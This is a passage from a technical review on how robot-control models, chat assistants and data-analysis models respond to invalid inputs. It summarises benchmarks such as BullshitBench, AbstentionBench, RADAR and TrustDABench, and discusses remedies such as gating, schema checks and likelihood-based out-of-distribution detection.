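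- With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes.
- With the route through the image blocked, it reached the object in none.
- With the direct route blocked, it reached the object in 64.

The model was therefore using its visual input, but the direct route pulled the arm back to where the object had been in training. In the original scenes, the arm still succeeded in 199 of 200 reaches with the direct route blocked. Both routes send the arm to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary tests do not reveal the problem.

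Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut, because the model uses the words to retrieve a familiar location. In three other models, including OpenVLA-OFT, they found a scene shortcut, where the arm carries out the scene's usual task whatever the instruction. They found that π0.5 takes the instruction shortcut, while Jiang and colleagues' results seem to show it taking the scene shortcut. Part of the difference may come from what each group recorded. Jiang's group recorded which object the arm went for, and Zhang's recorded where it went. The original object may sit where the requested one usually stands, so the same movement could count as either shortcut.

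Strengthening the route through the image and removing the direct route raised π0.5's success with moved objects in the Object suite from 16.6% to 40.8%, without retraining. Success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The change helps the arm find an object that is present, but gives it no way to stop when the object is missing.

### A scene that gives the task away

If a training scene always comes with the same task, the instruction adds little information beyond the image, so the model loses little by ignoring it, as with the X-ray questions. *LangForce* (2026) measured this directly by training one model on a set of tabletop tasks as usual and another with the instructions hidden. Across 24 tasks, the model with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the one without them 44.6%.

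Training data in which one scene allows many tasks should reduce this problem, and results on the Goal suite suggest that it does. When Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T models the instruction for a different Goal task, the models completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. But the same models never held still when told to eat the cream cheese. They had learned to use the instruction to choose between tasks, and nothing in their training showed them that they could do none of the tasks.

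### Teaching a robot to hold still

Telling the model to check the instruction first does not work reliably. Jang and colleagues added "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction, and none of the six models stayed still in any episode. On valid tasks, the extra sentence lowered SmolVLA's success from 75.5% to 1.0% and Fast-WAM's from 95.5% to 82.0%. Hou and colleagues got mixed results from a prompt that asked the model to check the instruction's premises. It lowered π0-FAST's completion of the original goal by 20.8 points under invalid instructions, but by 38.8 points under valid ones.

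Software can block all movement when the instruction field is empty, without affecting valid tasks. This check would not catch "xxx" or a fragment of someone else's conversation.

Jang and colleagues' gate covers more cases. At the start of an episode, the software computes one chunk for the given instruction and one for an empty instruction, using the same random numbers. If the distance between them is below a threshold, the instruction has barely affected the movement, so the robot holds still. Jang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances produced by changing only the random numbers while keeping the instruction fixed. For one GR00T model, the threshold was 1.179, and the median distance was 0.175 for "xxx" and 2.670 for valid instructions.

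In five of the six models, the gate stopped 96–100% of the meaningless inputs and wrongly stopped 0–5% of the valid ones. It did much worse on π0.5, where it let through 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes and stopped 22.0% of valid instructions, so success fell from 96.0% to 73.5%. The tasks it often blocked included the one π0.5 carries out by default. A request for that task changes the movement very little, so the gate treats it as if there were no request. The gate could also let through an impossible instruction that changes the movement.

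As a third remedy, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on the Goal demonstrations with three random seeds, replacing 15% of the instructions with empty, vague or random text and the matching movements with zeros. In 1,800 episodes with meaningless inputs, the resulting models never completed a task and rarely touched anything. Their success rate on valid tasks was 91.5–95.0%, compared with 92.5% for the same training without the replacements.

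However, the arm often drifted because small movements added up over 300 steps. Depending on the input, it stayed within 5 cm in 87.5–100% of episodes for one seed but in 1.0–57.0% for another. A slow drift of a few centimetres is much less dangerous than an unrequested grasp, so the strict measure may make this remedy look worse than it is in practice.

More seriously, the special training did not generalise to instructions that named absent objects. Given these, the retrained models never held still and completed some task in 66–70% of episodes, about as often as models without the training. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, much as the image model trained on blank images learned to decline only blank images.

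A model has to compare the instruction with the scene to detect a false premise. Most robot-control models don't produce written answers, but Hou and colleagues describe a VLA model that Hsieh and others (2025) trained to detect false premises and reply with a clarification or correction before it acts.

The comparison is harder for a robot that moves through a building, since a cup that is not in view may be somewhere the robot has not looked yet. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests navigation with instructions that name an object missing from the room they specify, such as a plate that is not in the kitchen. Adding only a "not found" action to a navigation model can make it give up before it has searched where the object might be.

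## Chat assistants: questions that make no sense

Unlike most robot-control models, a chat assistant can decline in plain words, and its developers train it to do so. After pretraining on a very large amount of text, the model learns in post-training how an assistant should reply, using examples and ratings. In some of the examples, the assistant turns down a request or admits that it doesn't know something. Many assistants still answer nonsense as if it made sense.

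### A hundred questions without answers

BullshitBench v2 consists of 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Each one uses real terms in a fluent sentence but rests on a premise that makes no sense. Arena, which ranks chat models by users' votes, has published results for it. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every reply. A reply is graded green (2 points) if it clearly rejects the question as incoherent, amber (1 point) if it points out a problem but still engages with the premise, and red (0 points) if it answers as though the question were valid. The final score is the average of the three grades.

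One of the legal questions is about the "per-paragraph fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. Fiduciary duties require company directors to act loyally and carefully in the company's interest. They apply to the directors, not to the paragraphs of a document, and lawyers have no unit for measuring them, so no further evidence would make the question answerable. A good assistant would explain this and perhaps ask what the user wants to find out, such as which decisions in the resolution carry the most legal risk.

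According to Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on the benchmark's published replies, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered this question even after noting that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term. It defined the term and built a system for scoring paragraphs with it. All three judges graded the reply red.

### From 2% to 91%

Arena reports results for 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The share of green replies ranged from 2% to 91%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest. Among other developers' models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78% and a test version of xAI's Grok 4.20 reached 67%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13%, while Mistral Large and GPT-4o-mini scored 2% each.

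The three largest American developers also differ in how much their models have improved:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | o3: 26% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro may be partly chance. The rise between Claude Opus 4.1 and the later Claude models is too large to be explained by chance. Arena also lists a score of 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps at a different reasoning setting. These results don't cover the newer models all three developers have since released.

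The benchmark contains no valid questions. A program that replied "This question makes no sense" to everything would score 100%, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell nonsensical questions from valid ones.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. With an ordinary prompt, a Llama model explicitly contested none of the false premises. When told to challenge premises, it contested 74% of the false ones but also 57% of the sound questions, in one case by wrongly objecting that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B contested 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. On a test like BullshitBench, both models would have appeared to improve greatly. Stronger models may be better at telling flawed questions from sound ones, as Claude Opus 4.8 was when prompted to check whether an image matched its question.

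### Noticing the nonsense and saying so

Orbis argues that BullshitBench rewards blunt refusal as well as the ability to notice nonsense. The grading instructions give 0 to a reply that reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers, and to one that offers the user something to act on without challenging the specific fault. A model that notices the problem and tries to help can therefore get the same grade as one that notices nothing.

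To estimate how often this happens, Orbis searched the 3,242 red replies (41% of the 8,000 published) for phrases such as "not a real concept". About 6% contained one. More red replies than that probably noticed the problem, because the search found such phrases in only a third of the green replies, all of which should contain an objection. But changing the 6% from red to amber would barely affect the ranking. Google's average score would rise from 0.63 to 0.68 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36.

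Reply length may also affect the grades, because an objection is easier to miss in a long reply. Claude's replies average about 1,500 characters, while those of other groups of models average roughly 3,800 to 4,400. A short reply doesn't guarantee a green grade, though, since Claude's red replies are as short as its green ones.

In a companion post, *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, Orbis discloses that the analysis took an afternoon with Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on the family of models at the top of the ranking. The analysis relied on text searches, and nobody classified the replies by hand. Its main point still seems right, because the green share measures how often a model clearly objects, even though some of Arena's charts call it a "detection rate".

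A different kind of test suggests that some models can detect more errors than they object to. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 identified about 96% of falsified definitions of software terms, whereas no OpenAI model scored above 48% on BullshitBench. However, the tasks differ, because asking a model to judge a definition implies that the definition may be false, and the model can compare it with the real one.

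### Do the judges favour their own families?

Each of the three judges grades models from its own developer, so Orbis checked for favouritism by comparing each judge's average grade for a developer's models with the other two judges' average. The GPT judge gave OpenAI's models 0.26 points more than the other judges did, while the Claude judge gave Anthropic's models 0.05 points less.

The GPT judge also gave higher grades overall. Its average across all models, calculated from the share of each grade it awarded, was about 0.16 points above that of the other two judges, so only about 0.10 of the 0.26 points is specific to OpenAI. Even that may not be favouritism, because the GPT judge awards amber far more readily than the Gemini judge in borderline cases, which would help any developer whose models often object and then answer anyway.

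The effect on the ranking is small, since each judge contributes only a third of the score. If the GPT judge had graded OpenAI's models as the other two did, those models' average score would have been about 0.09 points lower, and Anthropic's lead over them would have been slightly larger. This comparison can't reveal a bias that all three judges share, such as a preference for short replies. Testing for that would require people to grade a sample.

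The judges were unanimous on 70% of the replies. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.796 after accounting for the order of the grades. Researchers conventionally look for at least 0.800 before drawing firm conclusions. The judges' agreement is good enough to separate 91% from 13%, but probably not to rank models a few points apart.

### When a repair is reasonable

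Peter Gostev, who created the benchmark, discusses a less clear-cut question in *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). The user asks how much of the variation in software teams' release frequency to attribute to the code's indentation style and how much to the average length of its variable names, after controlling for the repository's age and average file size. Claude Sonnet replied that nobody could measure this meaningfully. Gemini objected at first but then called both features strong proxies for engineering culture, programming language and code quality. Gostev counts Gemini's reply as going along with the premise.

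Claude's reply may be the less accurate of the two. A researcher could measure every quantity in the question, and with data from enough teams, a regression would give an estimate for each feature. Gemini's reply also has some merit, because indentation and naming habits do differ between programming languages. But the estimates would not be evidence that either habit affects how often a team releases software. The best reply would explain what the regression could and couldn't show, but it is unclear how the judges would grade it.

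It is harder to defend a repair of the fiduciary question. Any score that came out of Gemini's system would be invented, and a user might take it to a board meeting. The grading instructions ask whether the user would go away still believing the nonsensical premise, which seems a sensible test. A reply that says the quantity does not exist and then answers a related real question would pass it and still be useful. (The same choice arises when a sound question comes with a data file that contains errors.)

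Real users also write questions that look like nonsense because they have misremembered a term. A charitable reading of these questions is often right, but BullshitBench doesn't test them. A model trained only to do well on BullshitBench might become worse at helping these users.

### Questions that lack an answer for other reasons

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of questions. It used more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, contain a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others rely on information that may have changed since the model's training, leave the user's intention unclear or omit a necessary detail. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the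 dog's weight. Adding the weight would make this question answerable, unlike the fiduciary question.

For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable questions out of existing problems by deleting everything before the final question. Their main measure is

abstention recall = (questions on which the model rightly abstained) / (questions on which it should have abstained).

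A reply counts as abstaining if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what makes the question unanswerable, even if it answers in part. This is more lenient than BullshitBench, where an objection followed by an answer usually gets amber or red. Gemini's fiduciary reply might well have counted as an abstention here. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was correct on 88% of a human-labelled sample.

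Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. No model was consistently best. Average recall was nearly the same for the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Size may matter slightly more on BullshitBench, where Arena reports that larger models tend to do better. However, Gostev saw no clear pattern in a small sample of open models.

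The models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old enough that their scores say little about current assistants. Comparisons between versions of the same model are more useful. The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy of their model after each stage of post-training, which allowed Kirichenko and colleagues to see what each stage did:

- The first stage trained the model on example replies and the second on preferences between replies. Both generally raised recall, but the first sharply lowered it for questions with missing details. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included few questions of this kind.
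- The last stage used reinforcement learning to reward replies that a program could verify as correct, and it lowered recall.

### More reasoning, less declining

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, so it has more opportunity to detect that a question is unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions were more accurate on answerable problems, but their abstention recall was 24% lower on average, and it was lower even in mathematics and science.

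The researchers also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning raised its accuracy, while recall stayed level on one dataset of incomplete maths problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The written steps often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer, and in some of them the model made up the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it is not.

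The effect on BullshitBench is smaller and less consistent. Orbis compared 25 models at different reasoning settings and found that more reasoning helped 8, hurt 11 and made no significant difference to 6. On the 0-to-2 scale, the average change was +0.04 for Anthropic, −0.09 for OpenAI, −0.10 for Google and −0.27 for Moonshot, the developer of Kimi.

Orbis attributes part of the harm from reasoning to longer replies. With reasoning, Claude's replies became 47 characters shorter on average and those of other models 155 characters longer, and models whose replies grew tended to lose points. Length can explain only a little of the harm, because the correlation is weak (−0.38) and 155 characters is a small addition to a reply of about 4,000. Accepting the premise may also be what makes replies longer, since a model that accepts it has more to write.

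One of Orbis' examples also fits a simpler explanation. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro began its reply to a legal question by stating that the effect in question was zero, and it got full marks. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent", built an answer from psychological theories and got 0. Orbis thinks the second reply shows deeper understanding. But a user who read it would probably believe that the question had an answer, so the lower grade seems fair.

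Gostev read some of GPT-5.4's reasoning and found a brief challenge to a premise, followed by many paragraphs of attempts to solve the problem anyway. He hypothesises that developers have rewarded models heavily for solving tasks and much less for identifying tasks they should not solve.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. Its expected score is

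0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2,

while declining scores 0. Guessing is better however unsure the model is, as long as it has some chance of being right. A developer who selects or trains models for high scores will therefore favour those that guess.

If a wrong answer instead costs one point, the same guess has an expected score of

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6,

and declining is better. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score is

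*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs three points and the 20% guess has an expected score of −2.2. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't match its formula.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used all-or-nothing grading. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts. They want to change these established benchmarks because a few extra tests for hallucination would have little influence by comparison. They did not train a model under the new scoring, so the paper doesn't show how much it would help.

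The argument doesn't directly cover nonsense questions. When no answer can be right, *p* is 0, so answering and declining both score 0 under all-or-nothing grading. Answering scores higher only if the grader sometimes marks a confident wrong answer as correct, which Kalai and colleagues note can happen when the grader is a language model. An indirect effect is probably more important, since a model that has learned to guess at answerable questions may also guess at questions that have no answer. If errors were penalized, answering nonsense would lose points, but only if the test included nonsense questions.

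### What the gaps between developers imply

Developers compete on many of the same public benchmarks, so all-or-nothing grading can't by itself explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91% and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. Arena concludes that developers can train models to reject nonsense. The jump from 43% to 79% within the Claude family supports this, as do the changes between stages of Tülu 3. Model size explains the differences poorly, since DeepSeek V3.2 has more parameters than Qwen 3.5 but scored 65 points lower.

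It is much less clear which part of the training matters. Orbis points to Anthropic's published aims, which favour correcting a user's mistake over going along with it. But Anthropic described such aims in June 2024, well before it released Claude Opus 4.1, which scored only 43%. The aims may have contributed, but something else must have changed between Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Imitating Claude's replies doesn't seem to be enough either. Anthropic has said that the developers of Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek trained them on large numbers of exchanges with Claude. On BullshitBench, those models averaged 0.646 points, compared with 0.656 for models with no known link to Claude. The exchanges may have contained few nonsensical questions. That would fit the experiments on Llama 2, in which the model's refusals depended on which training questions were paired with "I don't know". Qwen 3.5's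 high score remains unexplained.

A more direct test would be to train copies of one model with and without nonsensical questions, then ask every copy new nonsensical questions as well as strange but valid ones. This would show whether the training taught the model to recognise a bad premise or only to object more often.

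## Data analysis: tables with errors in them

People who ask a chat assistant a nonsensical question would usually otherwise have asked a person, who could have objected. Data analysis differs because the alternative to a language model was often a conventional program, which might have stopped with an error when given the same table.

Suppose a column of heart rates contains the values 62, 70, 9999 and 66. A schema that limits heart rates to 20–250 raises an error at the third value, and the program calculates no average. A language model might average all four values and report 2549.25, which is silent acceptance. It might drop the 9999 and report 66 without comment, which is silent repair. Or it might report 66 and add that it left out one impossible reading, which is reported repair.

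Silent acceptance is obvious here only because the column is short. If 999 other readings averaged 66, a single 9999 would raise the average to 75.9, which looks like a normal heart rate. In the short column, silent repair gives the right average if 9999 is the monitor's code for a lost signal. But if a nurse meant to type 99, the correct average is 74.25. A user can check the repair only if the model reports it.

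### Accuracy on corrupted tables

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested how well models answer questions about tables with planted errors of five kinds:

- missing data, meaning empty cells
- bad values, such as −1, 9999 or "TEST"
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- inconsistent formatting, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "weight = 22" in another
- inconsistent logic, such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts.

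Data scientists collected and cleaned public tables and wrote 53 questions about them. For each question and each kind of error that could apply, a small program corrupted at least one row or cell and at most 10% of the rows. The program always corrupted data that the question depended on, so a calculation that ignored the error would give a wrong answer or crash. It also produced a repaired copy of the table, which the researchers used to calculate the right answer. Some repairs removed a row, and others worked out a value from other cells, such as a body mass index from height and weight.

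The prompt described all five kinds of error and told the models to correct the data where they reasonably could and otherwise discard the row. These are the percentages of correct answers from models that could run Python code:

| Model | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
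| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 14.3 |

According to the paper's introduction, performance drops by 59% on corrupted tables. That figure is o4-mini's drop on logic errors, the worst of its five results.

Running code mainly helps with the arithmetic. Without code, GPT-4.1 answered 17.0% of the questions about clean tables correctly, and o4-mini 83.0%. But code also lets a model apply a generic routine, such as dropping every row with an empty cell, without working out what is wrong. Consistent with this, o4-mini with code was right 67.6% of the time when the correct repair was to drop rows, but 44.8% of the time when it had to derive or replace a value.

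Gu and colleagues ran four models on ten of the questions, with tables of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy stayed fairly stable across table sizes when the models used code, but without code it fell to nearly zero at the largest size, because the models tended to work through the table row by row. At the same token count, they did better on wide tables, which have fewer rows.

The score depends only on the final answer, so silent and reported repairs count the same. A model gets no credit for declining to answer, or for explaining a sensible repair that differs from the expected one. The responses marked wrong therefore include some that a user might prefer to a lucky guess.

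### Does the answer mention the error?

In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) tested whether models mention errors in the data. They either removed a cell needed for the answer or duplicated some rows, and had a second model judge the replies. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B mentioned the missing value in 44–60% of their answers, depending on the task, but mentioned the duplicates in only 6–27%. A model has to compare rows to find a duplicate, whereas it can see an empty cell without doing so.

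The scoring also shows how easy it is to repair data badly. The answer key effectively treats a missing value as 0, which is harmless in a sum but would lower the average of the four heart rates to 49.5.

These are small models, and the prompt did not mention data errors. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested larger models on preparing raw files for analysis. They measured the share of data hazards that each model reported, such as sources that disagree or records that cover only part of a period. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 74% of the hazards and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 85%. Many prompts named a hazard, though, and Haiku reported 57% of those that the prompt did not name.

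### When the table cannot answer the question

Some errors cannot be repaired. For *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to edit the files behind existing data analysis questions so that 1,205 tasks no longer had a supported answer. Human experts checked the results. Most edits removed necessary data, such as a column, a set of values or a whole file. Others introduced a conflict, either by recording two different values for the same fact or by giving two different columns the same header.

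The models under test could run code, and a judge model sorted their replies. The table pools the two data sets in the study:

| Model | Declined or asked for clarification | Noted the problem but still answered | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.8% | 15.0% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.6% | 6.6% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.7% | 9.5% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 7.6% | 84.1% |
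| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 4.5% | 90.9% |

The last column includes some replies that were empty or gave the wrong reason for declining. Shi and colleagues inspected such cases in one data set and found that 74.8% were silent failures. In some of the remaining cases, the model recognised that the data were insufficient but continued anyway.

Models hardly ever flagged conflicting evidence. They averaged 0.46% in those cases, compared with 16.49% when something was missing, on a score that gives full credit for declining to answer and half credit for noting the problem but still answering.

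The models' code may explain part of this gap. If a script uses a column that has been removed, Python stops with an error message, which the model then reads. Conflicting values cause no error, and a script can average them. Empty cells fall in between, since pandas, a common Python library for tables, skips them by default when it calculates an average. The results follow this order, with removed columns the easiest to notice, emptied values harder and conflicts the hardest. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they describe a similar tendency for models to continue with a calculation that runs instead of checking that the data support it.

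A prompt that warned about such problems improved the scores significantly, especially for stronger models, but they remained low.

### What a crash tells an engineer

When a program stops with an error, people can see that something upstream is broken. Chen and Arifuzzaman argue that a visible failure gets investigated, whereas a silent one may be noticed only after weeks of work have been built on it. Their example is a file listing the companies in the S&P 500 share index, with all the companies for each date in a single cell. A model treated the file as having one column per company and kept rewriting its parser until it ran out of attempts, so the run failed visibly. If it had taken only the first company in each cell, it would have produced a normal-looking table of returns for one share instead of the whole index.

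The 9999 in the heart-rate column carries similar information. If a loose cable causes it, an error log will show more of these values each day until someone replaces the cable. A model that silently drops them will produce plausible averages from fewer and fewer readings. The averages may also become biased, for instance if the cable slips mostly when the patient moves and the heart beats faster. Thomson and Schinazi made the same argument about network software, where tolerant receivers keep senders from learning about their faults.

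One argument for answering anyway is that most irregularities in real tables are harmless, and people use language models for this work because the models can cope with them. A strict program rejects "weight = 22" until somebody writes a rule for it, and the next file may need another rule. A pipeline that stops for every such case gets little analysis done, and its users may start to ignore its alarms.

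There is some evidence for this tolerance. Shi and colleagues also made harmless changes to 1,135 tasks, such as reordering rows, renaming a column with a synonym or splitting a table in two. Claude Sonnet 5 then failed 9.1% of the tasks it had solved before the change, GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B failed 37.0%. Reordering and renaming did little damage. For every model, adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations did the most damage. Including those rows in an average is much the same mistake as including the 9999.

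### The same content in a different file

Tolerance is less dependable when the file type changes. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested document services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on 1,000 medical, financial and social decision cases. Each case had the same content in plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV. All the files were valid, and a conventional program would have loaded the same values from each version of a case.

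The decision differed between at least two formats in 41.33% of instances. On one data set, average accuracy was 93.05% with plain text and 67.92% with CSV. Some of the disagreement is random variation between runs, but the format also affected how much the runs varied. On the same data set, OpenAI's service gave the same decision in three repeated runs for over 95% of cases in the other formats, but for 14% in CSV.

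Zhang and colleagues also asked each service to list up to ten facts behind its decision. A program sorted the facts into categories, such as age or symptom, and counted the evidence as changed if the facts listed for two formats shared less than 30% of their categories. This happened in 25.14% of instances. In 36.44% of those, or about 9% of all instances, the decision stayed the same, so a user who looked only at the decision would have missed the change.

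In one case, Google's service predicted that a bank customer would default when given his record in Markdown, citing his late payment and his balance. It predicted no default when given the same record in JSON, and the evidence it cited included his age, sex and marital status. The facts a model cites may not be the ones that determined its decision, so the 25.14% measures changes in the stated reasons. Some of the services ran on old models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

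### Rules before and after the model

Engineers can use a tolerant model and still enforce strict rules before and after it. First, a schema check tests whether the necessary columns exist, each header is unique and values fall within their limits. It can stop the whole job, or set aside the rows that fail and count them, so that the engineer still learns about the cable. Such rules could catch most of the bad values in RADAR and the duplicate headers in TrustDABench, but neither study measured how much they would help. Logic errors need a separate rule for each relationship, such as one requiring every ride to end after it starts.

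The second part is deterministic extraction, in which ordinary code loads the file and does the calculations. The model decides which column the user means or writes the code, but it doesn't copy or add up the numbers itself. In Gu and colleagues' tests, code raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 17.0% to 98.1% on clean tables, but only from 12.5% to 30.4% on tables with logic errors.

Extraction can also convert every file to one format. When Zhang and colleagues did this on two of their data sets, disagreement between formats almost disappeared, inevitably, since every file now had the same format. For OpenAI's service on one data set, converting CSV files to Markdown also raised accuracy from 69.93% to 98.67%. Running the same file three times and taking the majority decision helped much less, because the runs often repeated the same error.

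Checks on the model's output can include a range check, a second calculation and a comparison of row counts. The range check would catch a result of 2549.25 but not one of 75.9. Comparing row counts would show that an average of 66 came from three of four readings, so the user would know a reading had been left out even if the model's output didn't mention it.

Chen and Arifuzzaman tested a related procedure on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model plans the task and does it, and then a format check and a second call to the model examine the answer. If the answer fails, the model tries again or the program refers the case to a person. The share of hazards the model reported rose from 74% to 90%, and the average task score from 0.71 to 0.90, using about 1.36 times as many tokens. Most of the improvement in score came from planning, while retrying after a failed check contributed only about 6%. The procedure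 did not help two weaker models.

Nearly half of the improvement came from a more tolerant parser. In 15% of its ordinary runs, Haiku had wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the original program had rejected it, so output checks can cause false rejections too.

### Why valid JSON proves nothing about the input

Many pipelines require the model to reply in JSON, a text format of named fields, and check the reply against a schema. The reply `{"average_heart_rate": 66}` passes such a check. A model could have produced it from four good readings, from three good ones and a 9999, or from an empty file. The check doesn't use the table, so it can't distinguish these cases.

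Even when the input is sound, models often return valid JSON with wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents and transcripts into JSON. GPT-5.4's replies passed the schema check 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right. The scoring is strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American", so the share of seriously wrong values is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The study comes from a company that appears to have its own model in the ranking.

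A schema can even make silent failures more likely. If it requires a number in the heart-rate field and the software blocks any token that would break the schema, the model has to write a number even when the column is empty. Developers can let the model decline by allowing an empty value and adding a field for the reason, but the model might still not decline. The models in Shi and colleagues' study seldom did, even though they could reply in plain words.

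## Detecting invalid inputs and the cost of rejecting valid ones

Most of the remedies so far work for only one kind of input. For example, a speech detector can't check a table, and a limit on heart rates can't check an X-ray. A general detector would score any input by how likely it is to be invalid. Researchers have tried three signals: the probability a generative model gives the input, the model's confidence in its output, and its hidden activations. Nearly all of their tests measure how well a signal picks out unfamiliar inputs, so they give only indirect evidence of how well it detects invalid ones.

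### The probability of the input

A generative model trained on inputs alone estimates *p*(*x*), the probability of an input *x* (or its probability density, for images). An obvious approach is to reject inputs with a low *p*(*x*). This would have stopped the bracket model from answering `())(`, which had probability 0.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with Glow, an image generator that can calculate *p*(*x*) exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their measure is

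bits per dimension = −log₂ *p*(*x*) / *D*,

where *D* is the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the average gap corresponds to a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰ in favour of the house numbers. A filter for improbable images would have rejected the animals first.

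Glow gave the same result when trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, as did two other types of generative model. Averaging five copies of Glow did not help. The most probable images were those of a single solid colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

An example with one number per input shows how this can happen. Suppose the training values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density at *x* is then −*x*²/2 plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, the average log-density is −0.5 for the training data and −0.005 for a second data set with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The second set scores higher, although a set of values all so close to the mean would almost never come from the training distribution.

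House numbers are a similar case, because their pixels have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10's but vary less in all three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation for a simplified version of Glow in which these pixel statistics alone give the house numbers the higher likelihood, whatever the network's weights. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, as the approximation predicts.

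Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a more basic reason. To judge whether an input came from somewhere else, a detector needs

*p*(OOD | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x*),

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs average 0 and foreign ones average 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs treats −2 as just as suspicious as 2, although foreign inputs are hardly ever that low. A wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks inputs simply by size and separates the groups better (the AUC works out at 0.92, compared with 0.86). Something similar happened with real image features, where detection improved as the researchers made their model of the training data worse.

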